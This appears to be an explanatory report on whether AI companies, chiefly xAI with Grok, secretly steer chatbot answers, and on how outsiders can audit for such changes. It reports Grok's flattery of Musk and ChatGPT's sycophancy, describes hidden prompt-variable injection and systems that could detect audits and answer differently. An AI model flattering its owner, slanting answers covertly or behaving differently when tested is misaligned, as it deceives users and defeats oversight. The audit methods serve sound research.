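Grok's flattery of Musk in November 2025 is harder to explain. It started days after xAI introduced Grok 4.1, according to Complex's *Grok Glazingly Argues Elon Musk Is More Fit Than LeBron James*. Grok wrote that Musk was fitter than LeBron James, was a better role model than Jesus and would make a better communist than Stalin. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to trick a chatbot. Some users were clearly trying to get absurd answers, but The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler loving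 chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* notes that many of the questions were open-ended and that Grok seemed to praise Musk without being asked to.

It seems unlikely that Musk ordered a comparison with Stalin. He might have asked for kinder answers about himself and got far more than he wanted, but no public evidence shows this. Kirschenbaum (2026) reports in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* that many people suspected training had rewarded flattering answers. Grok's published prompt file did not name Musk but mentioned the preferences of its "creators", which TecnoAndroid's *Grok è un caso* takes as a hint of a built-in slant. The hint may be weak, because xAI's July comment about its developers' statements was a warning against copying them. The praise soon stopped and many of the posts disappeared, so xAI probably stepped in, and its records would show what it changed.

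### Changes that followed Musk's complaints

The strongest public evidence of an order comes from Musk's own posts. On 10 July 2025, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, he wrote "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning" (Latin Times, *Musk rails against own idiotic AI chatbot model declaring misinformation biggest threat*, 2025). By the next morning, Grok's answer had changed to low fertility rates, according to eWeek. Musk had also promised in June to "fix" Grok after it disagreed with him (Andrei, *Elon Musk says he wants to “fix” Grok after the AI disagrees*, 2025).

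The complaint, the promise and the change are all on the public record, but the link between them is an inference. It is a good one, because an overnight change in the promised direction would be quite a coincidence without an order. It still has two weaknesses. First, Musk has named several threats to civilization, including declining birthrates, Democratic state judges and empathy, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk is already raging at Grok 4*, so a new answer could have matched one of his opinions by chance. Second, Grok 4 was looking up Musk's posts before answering contentious questions in those same days, so it could have found his rebuke and changed its answer without an order.

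The New York Times tested Grok under successive prompts, using questions from the opinion researchers at NORC. Such a test can help separate these possibilities. If an old prompt brings back the old answer, the prompt caused the change. Under the 16 May prompt, for example, Grok declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics", according to The Decoder. But swapping prompts doesn't restore an old model or the posts a search would have found that day, and it can't show who asked for the new wording.

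By February 2026 Musk and xAI were openly advertising the slant. Musk promoted the new Grok 4.20 with screenshots of it answering "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, while ChatGPT and Claude answered yes. A spokesperson told Fox News that xAI had "engineered" the model "to pursue maximum truth" and that a "woke mind virus" had damaged its rivals. Together, these statements are close to an admission that xAI deliberately set the model's general direction, with Musk's enthusiastic support. They don't show that anybody chose the answer about stolen land, and a few screenshots of one-word answers can't show how Grok usually responds.

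The latest case is from October 2026. Tapan Parikh, a Cornell professor who leads the research studio Convovo, asked two models through their APIs to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The consumer apps declined to answer the same question, although Parikh said simple prompts could get round this.

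He then switched off web search for 30 races. Grok refused to choose in 27 of them and picked Democrats in the other three, while GPT still picked 24 Democrats. Grok's preference for Republicans therefore came from what it searched for and found. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its original answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. An engineer could have made Grok favour such sites, but a model trained to treat the mainstream press as unreliable might find them without help. Grok was also more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal, which suggests that no fixed rule made it choose Republicans.

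Parikh's team found that requests to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or fragments of text, that the researchers could neither see nor remove. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) raises the possibility that these were hidden instructions. The tokens could equally be routine descriptions of Grok's search tools, and their number doesn't show which they are. Grok's developer did not comment before the news site TechCrunch's deadline, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats*.

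GPT's result was even more one-sided than Grok's, although nobody at OpenAI formally holds an owner's power. A strong political preference in a model is therefore poor evidence that an owner ordered it.

### Evidence that Grok leaned left

Americans saw Grok as leaning left in 2025, which suggests that Musk was not successfully steering its politics to the right throughout the year. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans rated xAI's models second only to OpenAI's in left-leaning slant. When the researchers repeated the study in late summer,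 after the July edits, Grok was rated the most left-leaning of all, as Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*.

This is good evidence against the idea that Musk had general control over Grok's opinions. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist quoted by eWeek, makes the same point, saying that Grok criticises Musk every day even though Musk wants to control it. The findings are weaker evidence about any single edit, because the researchers asked about policies such as the death penalty and school vouchers, and a rule protecting Musk's name would barely affect the average across such questions. They also measured how slanted the answers seemed to readers, and Hall accepts that an answer can seem neutral and still be wrong.

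In a Washington Post test of 2026 models, Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, more often than it gave only right-leaning ones. On transgender rights, however, it gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* takes this as a sign that someone intervened on that subject. That is possible, but Musk has public opinions on so many subjects that a search through enough of Grok's answers would probably find a match by chance. The suspicion would be stronger if Grok kept the position when the question was reworded many times and had first taken it right after an update.

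The survey also supports part of xAI's defence. The company says that rival models have a liberal bias and that it is correcting for this in Grok. Most raters did see such a bias in most models, though this doesn't settle whether an owner may correct it in this way. Because a sincere correction and a private preference could both shift a model's answers to the right, an investigator can learn less from a general shift of that kind. The defence is much weaker for an instruction to ignore critics of two named men, which does nothing to balance answers about taxes or abortion.

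### Similar changes at other companies

Three cases from other companies show how far an investigator can get when the company explains itself.

Google said that Gemini drew odd historical pictures in 2024 because its tuning had not allowed for requests where showing a range of people made no sense. In the same month, according to Free Systems, Gemini refused to say whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Hall attributes the refusal, which Google quickly fixed, to excessive neutrality, but someone who saw only that answer might have suspected a grudge against Musk at a rival company.

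OpenAI described ChatGPT's burst of flattery in April 2025 as a training mistake. It had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. It then released the update even though some testers felt that something was off. The flattery went to every user and did not especially benefit Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so an engineering error is a much more believable explanation here than for Grok's praise of Musk.

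At Meta the pressure came from outside. Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued the company in 2025 because its AI had falsely connected him with the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. The appointment was public, but Meta may not disclose any changes it makes on his advice. If Meta AI's answers later move towards Starbuck's opinions, an investigator will have to work out whether Mark Zuckerberg wanted this, whether staff were carrying out a legal settlement, or whether they were fixing a real fault, and more than one of these could easily be true.

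### What would settle it

For most of the Grok cases, the decisive evidence would be inside the company. Each explanation would leave different traces, and investigators could test some of the explanations by experimenting on a working copy of the system, if the company had kept one.

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Test on a saved copy | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
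| An order | A message or meeting note from the owner before the edit; testimony from the person who made it | Undoing the edit restores the old answers | Work on the edit began before the owner knew of the answer |
| An unasked edit | An edit from one employee's account, with no request before it and surprise among managers after it | Undoing the edit restores the old answers | Managers had asked for the change or knew of it in advance |
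| An inference by the model | No relevant instruction in the complete prompt, and no reward in training for agreeing with the owner | Naming a different owner in the prompt changes whose views the model follows | The model favours the real owner whatever it is told about who built it |
| An engineering error | A change with another stated purpose, and bug reports from before the press noticed | The side effect also appears on subjects the owner doesn't care about | The effect appears only where the owner benefits |

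Experiments can't show whether an owner ordered an edit or someone made it unasked, because the text has the same effect either way. For the edit of 14 May 2025, an investigator would need to know which account made the change, whom its user reported to and what messages that user received in the hours before. It would also help to know whether xAI dismissed that person. But an owner can give an order by telephone, so finding no order in the messages would not rule one out, and the person who typed the instruction may be the only useful witness.

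Musk complains about Grok in dated public posts, so a researcher without inside access could list every complaint and check whether the answer he objected to changed within a day or two. The researcher would also need to check how often similar answers changed when he hadn't complained. If changes followed his complaints regularly and were less common otherwise, chance would no longer be a reasonable explanation. But this wouldn't prove that he ordered the changes, because the same pattern would appear if staff read his posts and acted without being asked, or if the model searched for his opinions.

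## Detecting a change by questioning the system from outside

Before anyone can work out who ordered a change, someone has to show that the answers changed. Outsiders can do this with a black-box test, in which they question the system and study only its answers. A journalist or a small research group can afford one, and the company doesn't have to cooperate. The main difficulty is that someone must have asked the same questions and saved the answers before the change.

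Reading one answer closely is not enough to detect a hidden instruction. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) includes two answers about abortion from the same model. For the first, the hidden instructions told the model only to be helpful. For the second, they told it to act as a respected member of a conservative Christian community and never mention its faith. The first answer set out common ground and points of dispute. In the second, the model wrote of "protecting the most vulnerable" and of helping mothers so that fewer would choose abortion, but did not mention religion. Both answers read like something a sensible person might write, and a user who saw only the second would have had no reason to suspect an instruction.

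### The procedure

An auditor who wants to catch such a change has six things to do, in this order:

1. Fix a set of questions. They should cover subjects the owner cares about and some he doesn't, in words that ordinary users might choose, and the wording must stay the same from then on.
2. Record a baseline by asking every question over several ordinary weeks. Save each full answer with its date, the model's version name, the account, the location and any links.
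3. Ask each question many times, in a fresh conversation each time, because the same system can answer the same question differently.
4. Code the answers, which means sorting them into categories such as "favours", "opposes", "balanced" and "refuses".
5. Compare the two periods with a statistical test, to see whether chance could explain the difference.
6. Check whether other topics, and rival companies' models, moved at the same time.

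Nobody can read tens of thousands of answers, so auditors often have another AI model score them. If the company behind that model updates it between the two periods, an apparent change may come from the scoring. Auditors can avoid this by having one version of the model score the answers from both periods together, with the dates hidden. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, an audit of six AI systems, Timoneda (2026) had two AI models score every answer and dropped the answers on which they disagreed. The models agreed in 93.9% of cases. When a person scored a sample of 700 answers, 78% of the scores were within one point of the models' on a scale from 0 to 10. That is accurate enough for comparing averages over many answers, although averaging wouldn't remove an error that both models share.

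The last step guards against blaming the owner for the news. Suppose the share of answers favouring higher tariffs rises by ten points in the week that a trade agreement collapses. If rival systems rise by eight points in the same week, the news probably accounts for most of it:

change peculiar to one system = its own change − the rivals' average change

Questions on other topics help show whether a change is targeted. If answers grow longer and vaguer on every subject, the company has probably released a general update, whereas a shift on one subject alone is more suspicious. But slanted training can spread to unrelated topics, so a broad shift doesn't rule out deliberate slanting by the owner.

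Rival systems are an imperfect comparison because they draw on different sources. If a large publisher began to block one company's crawler halfway through a study, that company's system could give different answers even though no one there had changed it.

### How many answers are enough

Take a single question, such as whether a country should raise tariffs, and suppose that half of the baseline answers favour raising them. The auditor wants to notice if the share rises to 60%. The number of answers this takes depends on two choices. The false-alarm rate is how often the test would report a change when nothing had changed, and researchers usually accept 5%. Power is how often the test would notice a real change of the stated size. A common choice is 80%, which means missing one such change in five. The standard formula is:

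n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of answers in each period, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares before and after. The constant z₁ is 1.96 for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. With shares of 0.5 and 0.6, n is about 385.

Detecting a smaller change takes far more answers, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. To detect a rise from 50% to 55%, the auditor needs about 1,560 answers per period. If the owner settles for a five-point change instead of a ten-point one, the auditor needs four times as many answers.

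Watching many topics also raises the number of answers needed. With 50 topics and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, an auditor should expect two or three alarms in every round even if the company has changed nothing. The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the auditor tests each topic at 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the round at or below 5%, but z₁ rises to 3.29 and the auditor needs about 840 answers per topic, or 42,000 in each period. Frequent testing causes the same problem, since even a single topic tested daily at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

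Comparing the system with a rival also takes more answers, because the rival's answers vary by chance too. If the rival stays at 50% while the suspect system rises to 60%, the auditor needs about 780 answers from each system in each period.

### Why repeats can mislead

Those 385 answers are good evidence of how the system responds to the auditor's question as he worded it, but much weaker evidence of how it responds on the topic in general.

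Suppose an auditor asks ten questions about immigration, 40 times each. In the baseline, the system always takes the restrictive side on five of them and the liberal side on the other five, so 50% of the 400 answers are restrictive. Later, all 40 answers to one of the liberal questions become restrictive. The restrictive share rises to 60%, which is a clear change in a test that treats every answer as a separate observation. The change is real, but the answers to the other nine questions stayed the same, and a single word in the tenth may have caused it. If the auditor instead treats the ten questions as the sample and compares each with its own baseline, the average rise is ten percentage points with a standard error of ten points, which is hardly any evidence of a change on immigration questions in general.

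Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of repeats per question, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one question are, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 40 repeats and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 20.5. For estimating the system's average position on the topic, 400 answers from 10 questions are then about as useful as 20 independent answers. After a modest number of repeats, an auditor learns more by adding questions.

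The advice reverses for a narrow rule. If an auditor suspects that a system refuses to name its owner as a source of misinformation, only that one question matters, and asking it 385 times is the right design. The auditor should still spread the repeats over many days. A system that searches the web will retrieve roughly the same news all afternoon, so its answers from one afternoon will be more alike than they would be by chance.

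### Comparing whole texts

Sorting answers into "favours" and "opposes" can miss changes in emphasis or tone. Kröger and Barkett use a test that compares the texts directly. They adapted it from Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues (2025) developed to check whether someone had copied a company's system prompt.

The auditor first collects the same number of answers to each question before and after the suspected change. An embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, then processes every answer, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The auditor averages the lists from each period to get μ₁ and μ₂ and calculates how closely the two averages point in the same direction:

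s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| × |μ₂|)

A value of 1 means the same direction, and lower values mean that the two sets of answers differ more. Two batches from an unchanged system also differ a little, so the auditor must estimate how low s would fall by chance. For each question, he mixes the old and new answers, splits them at random into two equal groups and calculates s again. He repeats this shuffle many times. If the company changed nothing, it makes no difference which answers came first, so the real value should be similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which s is at or below the real value. Kröger and Barkett report a change when the p-value is below 5%.

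They tried this on pairs of system prompts. In most pairs, one prompt was neutral and the other added a belief; in the rest, the two were identical. In the hardest trial, they gave a model quiet sympathy for a conspiracy theory, such as a faked Moon landing, and told it not to state the belief openly. The questions were about general matters such as economic inequality and schools, but the test still detected 185 of 186 edits across three models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Over all their experiments, it missed 10 of 454 edits and raised 5 false alarms in 196 unchanged pairs.

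Those prompts were only a few sentences long, so Kröger and Barkett also used Grok 4's real prompt, which xAI had published. They wrote a variant by hand that kept its structure but favoured a conservative Christian worldview. Its instructions included preferring answers in line with "traditional values" and checking the media against "biblical values". The test correctly classified all 37 comparisons that involved the edited prompt and all 13 that did not.

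The perfect score shows only that the test reliably detects one heavy edit, because all 37 comparisons used the same edited prompt, which changed several instructions at once. The questions were also broad, covering matters such as pandemic rules and prayer in schools, so adding a single line about one politician to the prompt might not affect any of the answers.

The prompt used as the neutral baseline still contained xAI's line about "politically incorrect" claims. This did not harm the experiment, but it shows that the test measures only changes from the baseline, so it would miss any slant already present when the auditor recorded it.

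The test is also too sensitive for its results to justify an accusation. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge this and suggest adding methods that estimate a model's political position. They tested only prompt edits, not training or changes to search. When a system searches the web, each day's news would change the wording of its answers and might set off the test constantly. The test is probably most useful as an easy first check on systems with search switched off. If it detects a difference, someone can then code the answers to see what changed and in which direction.

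### Sudden steps during an election

Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, built a far larger record of real systems. They put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024 and published the data. *Peering inside political AI*, an account from MIT CSAIL, where several of them worked, gives a total of over 16 million answers. That is roughly one answer per question, model and day, so the study's strength is its number of questions rather than repeated answers to the same question on the same day.

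The researchers included questions that the news might affect and others whose answers should stay the same. After the Democrats formally nominated Kamala Harris on 5 August, the models associated Joe Biden less with nearly every trait except "incompetent". "Charismatic" moved mostly to Harris and "trustworthy" towards Trump. The researchers don't claim the nomination caused these shifts, because many other things happened in the same weeks.

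A second pattern matters more for detecting quiet changes. Some models' answers changed abruptly on particular dates, even though the models had no web access and the researchers used deterministic settings, which should make a model answer the same question the same way every time. Some of these changes coincided with version updates, but others had no such explanation.

News can't easily explain a sudden step in the answers of a model that reads no news, and chance would scatter the answers instead of moving them together on one day. The company had probably changed something, perhaps the model, the computers that run it, the hidden text or a filter. Even a harmless change of hardware can alter some answers slightly through rounding. The steps are good evidence that companies change their systems without outsiders knowing, but they are not evidence that the purpose was political. An investigator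 who later obtains internal records from those months could check them against the published data.

### Two versions of Grok

Timoneda detected a political change between two releases of Grok by comparing new conversations with ones he had saved. In February 2026 he ran a script with Grok 3 in which an invented user gradually revealed a view on abortion, asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. In July he ran the same script with Grok 4.3. There were five kinds of user, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, with 50 conversations for each. A single AI model scored both sets from 0, for a complete ban on abortion, to 10, for no legal limits.

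Grok 3 hardly ever took a position until the user pressed a second time, when it answered 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones. Its positions tended to agree with the user's, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 stopped agreeing with liberals. Its scores for strong liberals averaged 4.7, 4.6 and 3.9 over the three turns, while strong conservatives got 0.83. It also answered conservatives more often than Grok 3 had.

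An auditor could easily have missed all this, because many studies score a refusal as 5, the middle of the scale, on the grounds that a model which declines to choose is neutral. With that scoring, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72, which looks like almost no change because the many refusals hide the answers people actually got. Leaving refusals out can also mislead, because the users who get an answer from one version may differ from those who get one from the next. Timoneda avoids both problems by reporting separately how often each kind of user got an answer and what the answer was.

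He writes that the data show that Grok's behaviour changed, but not why. The direction of the change fits Musk's public statements, but it could also have been a side effect of other training. The February conversations weren't part of the plan he registered in advance, so the comparison is exploratory. Nobody can repeat it, because Grok 3 is no longer available to query. Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders have only saved answers to work with, so an investigator who becomes suspicious a month later can't collect a baseline.

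### What a lean does not prove

Convovo's October 2026 study of voting recommendations found a strong party split between Grok and GPT, but it doesn't show whether either system had changed. Convovo asked both systems about each of 479 races three times, with web search on. Lin (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (roughly, "Does AI have party leanings too?"), worked out the counts from Convovo's public data. Among the answers that picked one of the two parties, 92% of Grok's were for Republicans and 97% of GPT's were for Democrats. Press reports such as the one in IBTimes UK wrongly describe these figures as shares of all answers.

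| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in total | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
| Picks from the two main parties | 1,038 | 1,111 |
| Picks for the favoured party | 952 Republican | 1,082 Democratic |
| Favoured party's share of two-party picks | 91.7% | 97.4% |
| Favoured party's share of all answers | 66.2% | 75.3% |

Both leans are large on either measure, but refusals could create a false trend if someone repeated the study. If Grok began to refuse in the 86 cases where it picked a Democrat, its Republican share of two-party picks would rise from 92% to 100%, even though it recommended Republicans no more often than before.

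Convovo ran the main test on one day, 21 October, so the results can't show whether either model would have answered differently in September. Without a known change, there is no edit to look for. Each model's 1,437 answers also came from a single prompt wording, which demanded a name and forbade hedging. They are strong evidence of how the models respond to that demand, but weaker evidence of how they respond to the many gentler ways a voter might ask.

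In the 30-race trial without search, GPT kept picking Democrats and Grok mostly refused. Convovo then repeated it with all 479 races. Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. Parikh concluded that Grok's lean depends on what it searches for and that GPT's is in the model itself.

The evidence is better for GPT than for Grok. GPT kept choosing one party without any search results, so the preference must come from somewhere else. Grok's refusals leave no choice to measure and may conceal a preference of its own. The 479-race run also made two changes at once, turning search off and listing the candidates' names and parties. Lin reports that Convovo also tried a version with the original wording, which is the better comparison because only the search differs.

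The models' searches differed before they had read anything. According to IBTimes UK, GPT more often looked up healthcare and abortion, and sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican. Grok more often looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy, and was more likely to search for both candidates. Auditors should therefore save search terms wherever a system shows them, because a change in what it looks up may reveal more about the cause than a change in its final answer.

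Researchers can also track the length of the hidden text. An API usually reports how many tokens it processed, so they can subtract the tokens they sent to find how many were hidden. For Grok, this leaves the roughly 1,240 unseen tokens that UA.News mentions, enough for perhaps 900 English words. If the number fell when search was off, at least part of the hidden text would probably concern the search tools. If it jumped on the day the answers shifted, someone had probably edited the text. A steady number is weaker evidence that the text is unchanged, because an engineer can replace one sentence with another of the same length.

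### What outsiders cannot reach

OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested a developer API, which doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The objection is fair for voters, since both consumer apps declined the same direct question. But it also means that an audit that finds no slant in the API can't rule it out in the app. In the summer of 2025, for example, an audit of Grok's business version would have missed much of the slant in the public one. Like Convovo, Timoneda used APIs to test the three commercial systems in his main study.

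Testing the app itself is harder. Companies' terms of use commonly forbid automated querying of consumer products, and a company can close the accounts a study depends on. Having volunteers ask the questions by hand and send in their conversations is closer to ordinary use, but slow. A topic that needs 840 answers per period would take 84 people asking ten questions each in every period.

What a system knows about a user can also change its answers. *AI Pandering* (2026) used AI-driven users who never stated their ideology and found that ChatGPT and Grok adapt to the politics they infer from a conversation. In Timoneda's audit, Claude took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and refused 97% of the time with everyone else. Grok 4.3 refused 98% of the time when a user revealed nothing beforehand. An auditor with a single blank account would therefore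 have learned almost nothing about how Grok treats conservatives and liberals, and one who used his own account might mistake a change in what the system knew about him for an edit to the system. Random assignment deals with this because the invented users then differ only in the politics they reveal, but it requires more answers, since each kind of user needs a separate set and there are five kinds.

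A company could also recognise the test. If an auditor publishes his questions, or always sends them from the same account at the same hour, an engineer could make the system answer those requests as before while everyone else gets the new answers. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars that cut their emissions only when they detected a laboratory test. There is no public evidence that an AI company has done this to a political audit, but it is easy to guard against. The auditor can publish some of the questions, keep the rest private and unchanged, and send both from many ordinary accounts. If the answers to the private questions change while the answers to the public ones don't, he has a reason to ask for the company's records.

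## Disclosing the instructions and checking that the disclosure is true

A company could spare investigators much of this questioning by publishing its instructions. AI Futures Project called for this in *Make The Prompt Public*, written while Grok's remarks about South Africa were still in the news. The essay argues that a public system prompt would stop the quickest abuse, because everyone could see a crude edit and judge the company for it. A public model spec would address slower abuse, which is done through training. Fraud law and whistleblowers would deter a company from publishing one text and using another.

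### What publication can prevent

xAI has already tried the first part. After the May 2025 incident it put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and where each edit leaves a dated record. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduce some of the edits that followed Grok's antisemitic posts that July. On 9 July xAI deleted the line about "politically incorrect" claims. On 12 July it added a new line that again allowed politically incorrect answers if they were well substantiated. Three days later it told Grok to rely on its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Without the repository, few people outside the company would have known that the deleted idea was back within three days.

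However, publication didn't stop xAI from making these edits. It deters an owner only if what people find would embarrass him, and political edits are unlikely to embarrass an owner who advertises his chatbot's politics. Publication probably works best against edits that nobody would defend in public, such as the February line that shielded Musk and Trump, which xAI withdrew after users found it.

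A model spec shows less about what a company has done, because it only states an aim. An owner could slant the sample answers used in training without changing the spec. Graham and colleagues trained on free-market answers that were mild and factually defensible, so a typical spec would hardly have ruled out any one of them. A spec still gives outsiders a standard to test the model against, and OpenAI publishes a set of test questions for this purpose.

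The published spec may also not be the one in use. In 2023 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, with 58 principles in about 1,200 words. In 2025 Richard Weiss extracted a much longer document from Claude Opus 4.5, about 14,000 tokens long. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic had used this document in training and confirmed that it was authentic. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but until the longer document came out, an auditor who compared Claude with the 2023 principles would have used the wrong standard.

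### Would a company dare to publish a false prompt?

AI Futures Project compares publishing a false prompt to a food company lying about calories. It argues that companies have reasons to lie about many things, but most are honest about most things because regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. If a chief executive published a spec telling the model to obey the law but secretly had his staff train it to obey him, AI Futures Project expects that an employee would report him and collect a reward, and that the company would face at least a charge of securities fraud.

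That example involves a very large lie and a team of potential witnesses, whereas a prompt edit may involve one engineer. Prosecutors might also struggle to show that a sentence about one politician mattered to investors in a company as large as SpaceX. Staff also need to feel safe speaking up. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

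If silence is easier than lying, the owner can also publish nothing, or publish an honest prompt once and then stop updating it. Fraud law does little to prevent either unless the company has promised to keep the text current. AI Futures Project proposes that governments require publication, which would close part of this gap, and suggests that a requirement in any large market could force companies to be open everywhere.

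Some instructions are too dangerous to publish in full. For example, a spec might list the bomb-making techniques that a model must never explain, and publishing it would reveal those techniques. AI Futures Project would let a company black out such a passage if the company explained why and had independent experts confirm that the passage contained no unrelated instructions. It cites as a precedent Anthropic's tests for nuclear risks, in which government specialists didn't tell Anthropic exactly what they were testing for.

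This could work for a spec that changes a few times a year. It would be harder for a prompt that changes several times a week, since the experts would have to check the hidden passage again after every edit. The company would have to let someone other than the owner choose the experts. The experts would need to read the whole passage, because someone reading only a summary could easily miss a single added sentence about a politician.

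Companies also say they keep prompts secret to protect their methods and to stop attackers from finding ways round the safety rules. But outsiders already extract many prompts by questioning the models. Of the 202 prompts for general-purpose systems that Neumann and colleagues collected, 170 came from public collections made by enthusiasts and 32 from official sources. So secrecy keeps the text from ordinary users more reliably than from determined attackers.

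### What companies publish now

The table shows what five American companies publish. It uses the Future of Life Institute's evidence up to 3 June 2026 and, for xAI, the company's GitHub page as of September.

| Company | Prompt of its consumer chatbot | Model spec |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published since August 2024, with later changes | Constitution, rewritten in January 2026 |
| OpenAI | Not published | Model Spec of about 28,000 words, last revised in December 2025 |
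| Google | Not published | None in detail |
| Meta | Not published | Promised, not yet published |
| xAI | Published since May 2025, not updated since late 2025 | None in detail |

Anthropic and xAI were also the only two of these companies publishing current prompts in the July 2025 edition of the index. None of the others had joined them after a year of public argument about Grok.

How much a company discloses doesn't closely follow who holds its votes. Google, where no single person has a majority, publishes neither its prompts nor a spec. Musk and Zuckerberg can each outvote all the other shareholders in their companies, yet xAI has published prompts and Meta has promised in its safety framework to publish a spec. Meta's spec is to cover the model's honesty, its values and whether it accepts being shut down, and Meta says it will then report how well its models comply.

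xAI's repository is no longer a reliable guide to Grok. xAI's GitHub page gives 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update, while the Future of Life Institute puts it in December. On either date, the files are older than Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7. The newer models might run on the same text, but xAI changed its prompt several times in one week of July 2025, so ten months without an edit seems unlikely. The company hasn't abandoned GitHub, since it updated its coding tool and the code behind X's main feed in September 2026.

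The lapse may explain why the Future of Life Institute still describes xAI as regularly releasing its prompts, while Willison in April 2026 called Anthropic the only major AI company that publishes the prompts of its chat products. The index's overall grades are also an unreliable guide to what a company publishes. Google earned a B- for information sharing without publishing either document, because that grade covers ten different measures.

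Anthropic's record is the easiest to use. Willison had an AI tool split Anthropic's page of past prompts into separate dated files so he could see what had changed between two versions of Claude. Neumann and colleagues used the same archive to show that within months Anthropic had tightened its rules on fiction, from permitting some sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content. Few users would have noticed from Claude's answers alone that a written rule had changed.

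The two published specs also deal with orders from a company's own leadership. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to support human oversight, but only by legitimate authority, and lets it refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. AI Futures Project hoped for something similar when it considered an executive who rewrites the spec at the last moment, and it expected a well-aligned model to refuse him. Such a clause may protect against an order given to an existing model, but it does much less to stop a company from training the next model on a different constitution.

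OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits its models from steering users to pursue an agenda, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out relevant facts. The rule is in a chapter on seeking the truth, and everything in that chapter ranks at the two lowest of the Spec's five levels of authority, below system messages. OpenAI has promised that adjustments to its own consumer products won't override anything above the lowest level. But it doesn't publish ChatGPT's system prompt, so nobody outside the company can read it to check whether OpenAI is keeping that promise.

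### Why the published prompt may not be the one that runs

The best evidence of a mismatch comes from xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. The company blamed instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line had never appeared in the published prompt history. By xAI's account, then, Grok ran for 16 hours on text that the public had not seen, less than two months after the company promised openness. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested updating the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live. That would keep staff from forgetting to publish a prompt, but an owner could still order someone to turn off the copying.

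A company can also publish a genuine file that leaves out part of what the model receives. The Grok 3 prompt on GitHub was a template with switches and slots. For example, a line about searching the web appeared only when search was on, and a passage about remembering earlier conversations appeared only when memory was on. The published file doesn't contain the rendered prompt, which is the text the model receives once every switch is set and every slot is filled.

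A demonstration under the name recombine-ai misled a model by inserting false claims through such a slot, a prompt variable. The published template stayed the same, so someone checking its edit history would have found nothing wrong. This shows that the method is possible, but it is not evidence that xAI or any other company has used it.

Published prompts can also omit tool descriptions, the instructions on what each of the model's tools does and when to use it. In May 2025 Willison found that Anthropic left them out, and the Future of Life Institute reports that it still did in 2026. A search tool's description could specify which subjects to look up or which sources to trust, so it could affect political answers as much as the main prompt does. AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that some people had suggested the South Africa instruction reached Grok through a peripheral tool,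 in which case publishing the main prompt would not have revealed it.

A company may also publish instructions for only some of its products. Anthropic's published prompts cover its website and mobile apps but not its API. By contrast, xAI's repository included text that the company inserts before requests to Grok's API, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). An up-to-date copy of that text might explain the unseen tokens that researchers found in requests to Grok 4.7.

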